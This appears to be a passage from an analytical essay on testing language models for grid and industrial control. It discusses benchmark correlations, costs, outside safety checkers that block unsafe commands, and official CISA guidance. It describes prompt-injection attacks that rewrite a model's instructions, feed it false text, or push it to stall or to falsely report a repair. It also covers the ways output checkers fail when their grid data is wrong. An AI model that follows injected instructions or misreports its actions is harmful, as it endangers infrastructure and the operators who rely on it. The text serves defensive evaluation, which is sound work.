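The case for role-specific benchmarks is that a score from the wrong job may pick the wrong model. How often would it? If the scores follow a bell curve, the chance that the better attacker of two models is also the better defender is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

where r is the correlation between the two skills. Kassianik and colleagues' correlation of 0.64 gives 72%. The 0.45 among their ten best hackers gives 65%, which beats a coin toss, though not by a lot.

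Those ten models averaged 77.1% as investigators. A buyer who chose the best hacker, GPT-5.5, would have got a model that scored 81.0%, about 4 points above that average. A buyer who tested the models as investigators would have found Opus 4.8, which scored 93.9%, about 17 points above it.

Cost is an obvious argument against such benchmarks. The 24-model design would cost about $66,000 and take 5,520 hours of running time at $15 and 75 minutes per session, the upper limits that Singer and colleagues gave for a network attack. Sessions that consist mostly of short messages should be cheaper, but the estimate covers only testing the models as operators against misleading messages. The simulator, the other jobs and the ordinary shifts would cost extra. A national laboratory could afford this, and a small waterworks without the budget could use the published results.

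Test results also go out of date quickly. CAISO's tool took about a year to get from pilot to daily use, and developers may replace a model several times in a year, so a score might be out of date before the model reaches the control room. A supplier could rerun the same scenarios in the simulator on each new version, as long as some attacks stay secret. Plants can also keep their results valid for longer by installing open models on their own machines, which Khuhro mentions as a way to protect a company's data. Such a model would stay the same until the company chose to change it.

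The objection I find hardest to answer is that general exam scores, which are free, may predict well enough. They did across the wide range of models that Panfilov and colleagues tested, but a buyer's shortlist will contain only strong models, and the scores may be less useful for telling those apart.

It seems sensible to use general scores to rule out weak models, then choose among the rest with a test in the actual job. Even 60 sessions per model would reveal a candidate that fails three times as often as another. The plant should test the whole system it plans to install, in its own setting. Practitioners at the panel Khuhro describes advised validating a tool separately for each use and each part of the grid, because good results in one may not carry over to another.

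### If something else checks every action

Perhaps the model's resistance to manipulation doesn't matter much, provided something else checks each action before it reaches the equipment. If an attacker persuades the model to open the wrong breaker, a program that calculates the command's effect can block it.

TwinGridShield, a program of this kind, accepts only a few types of command, such as changing a generator's output or opening a line. It calculates how power would flow through the grid after each command and blocks the command if part of the grid would be cut off, a line would overload or too many customers would lose power. Rafy ran 500 trials under attack on a simulated 14-node grid, and 421 of the proposed commands were unsafe. A filter that looked for suspicious phrases let 210 of them through, while TwinGridShield let none through.

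No language model took part, however. The commands came from a random process that Rafy set to choose an unsafe action 84% of the time. Rafy also used the same grid calculation to label the commands and to check them, and says the zero therefore shows only that the program follows its own rules.

In another experiment, the program had wrong information about the grid. When its figures for customers' demand were off by up to 20%, it accepted 5.63% of the unsafe commands. When the lines could carry 20% less power than its data showed, it accepted 30.09%. Even with a 5% error in the line limits, it accepted 10.24%.

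SiLR uses language models and handles a grid that already has overloaded lines. It tries each proposed action on a copy of the simulated grid and allows it only if no new line overloads and no overloaded line gets noticeably worse. Checking each line separately matters because an action that changes the overloads on two lines from 10 units each to 19 and 0.1 would lower the total but nearly double the overload on one line.

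When SiLR rejects an action, the model proposes another. This raised the number of episodes in which a small Qwen model repaired the grid from 1 of 21 without any check to all 21. A stricter check, which admitted only actions that solved the whole problem at once, blocked every useful first step, and the model never succeeded.

Attackers could rewrite the model's instructions and add false text to everything it read, but none of the 60 attack episodes succeeded. The 95% interval for the success rate still runs up to 6%. An attack counted as a success only if the grid ended up worse than if nobody had intervened, or if the model falsely reported a repair. One attack tried to make the model stall with harmless, useless actions. If the model stalled and the lines stayed overloaded, the attack still counted as a failure, even though a stall could be what the attacker wanted in an emergency.

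SiLR also lets an overload worsen by 5% at each step, because the available settings are coarse. Over an episode's eight steps, this could in principle compound to 48%. Like TwinGridShield in its main experiment, SiLR had a perfect copy of the grid to check against, which no real plant has.

An outside check makes the model's own resistance to attack matter less, but the choice of model still affects the risk. Suppose one model proposes an unsafe action in 10% of attacks and another in 20%, and the check wrongly accepts 5.63% of unsafe actions from either. Unsafe actions then get through in about 0.6% of attacks on the first model and 1.1% of attacks on the second. Both rates are far lower than they would be without the check, but the second is still twice the first. Both would be higher if the attacker could keep trying, or could falsify the readings that the model and the check rely on.

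The check can't make a model competent either. On a second simulator, for managing batteries in buildings, Gemma-3-12B completed 10 of 15 episodes under SiLR, while two other models completed all 15.

An outside check also doesn't help much with the jobs that models have now. A power-flow calculation can test a proposed switching action, but it can't show whether NIVA has quoted the right procedure or whether CAISO's tool has missed a conflict between two outages. The outside check on an adviser is a person who may be tired. The argument against testing a model's own resistance is therefore strongest for a model that chooses from a short list of commands and has an accurate simulator to check them, and much weaker for one that advises.

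### What the authorities ask for

The most detailed official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with its Australian counterpart and seven other agencies from the US, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK.

The agencies advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because the models are unreliable and invent facts. A plant that followed this advice wouldn't let a model do what the crews in NRT-Bench did. They also want a person involved whenever AI actively controls equipment, and a way to fall back on ordinary automation or manual control.

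They recommend testing the AI first on equipment built for the purpose, then on more realistic systems that may include real hardware, and only after that in the live plant. Owners should measure how often it raises false alarms and misses real events, and regularly have someone attack it to look for weaknesses.

The agencies urge more caution with systems that change controls than with those that only make recommendations, but they don't propose a separate test for each job. They also don't suggest comparing models or warn against judging a defender by its attack score. In their worked example, an imaginary system that predicts generator failures, they set a target of 25% less downtime but give no number for false alarms, saying only that these should be "rare".

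The guidance is also voluntary. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for AI in critical infrastructure, but lawmakers have postponed them to December 2027. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission is rewriting its AI strategy, but the plans its officials describe in FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* concern the agency's own work, such as saving inspectors time on administration. Khuhro mentions compliance with NERC CIP, North America's security standards for the grid, but no standard for how well a model must do its job.

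CISA and its partners already advise owners to make suppliers explain what the AI in their products does, and to expect a warning if a supplier learns that the AI can give improper advice. For now, a plant could add a contract clause requiring results from a test of the model in the job it will do, repeated whenever the supplier changes the model.
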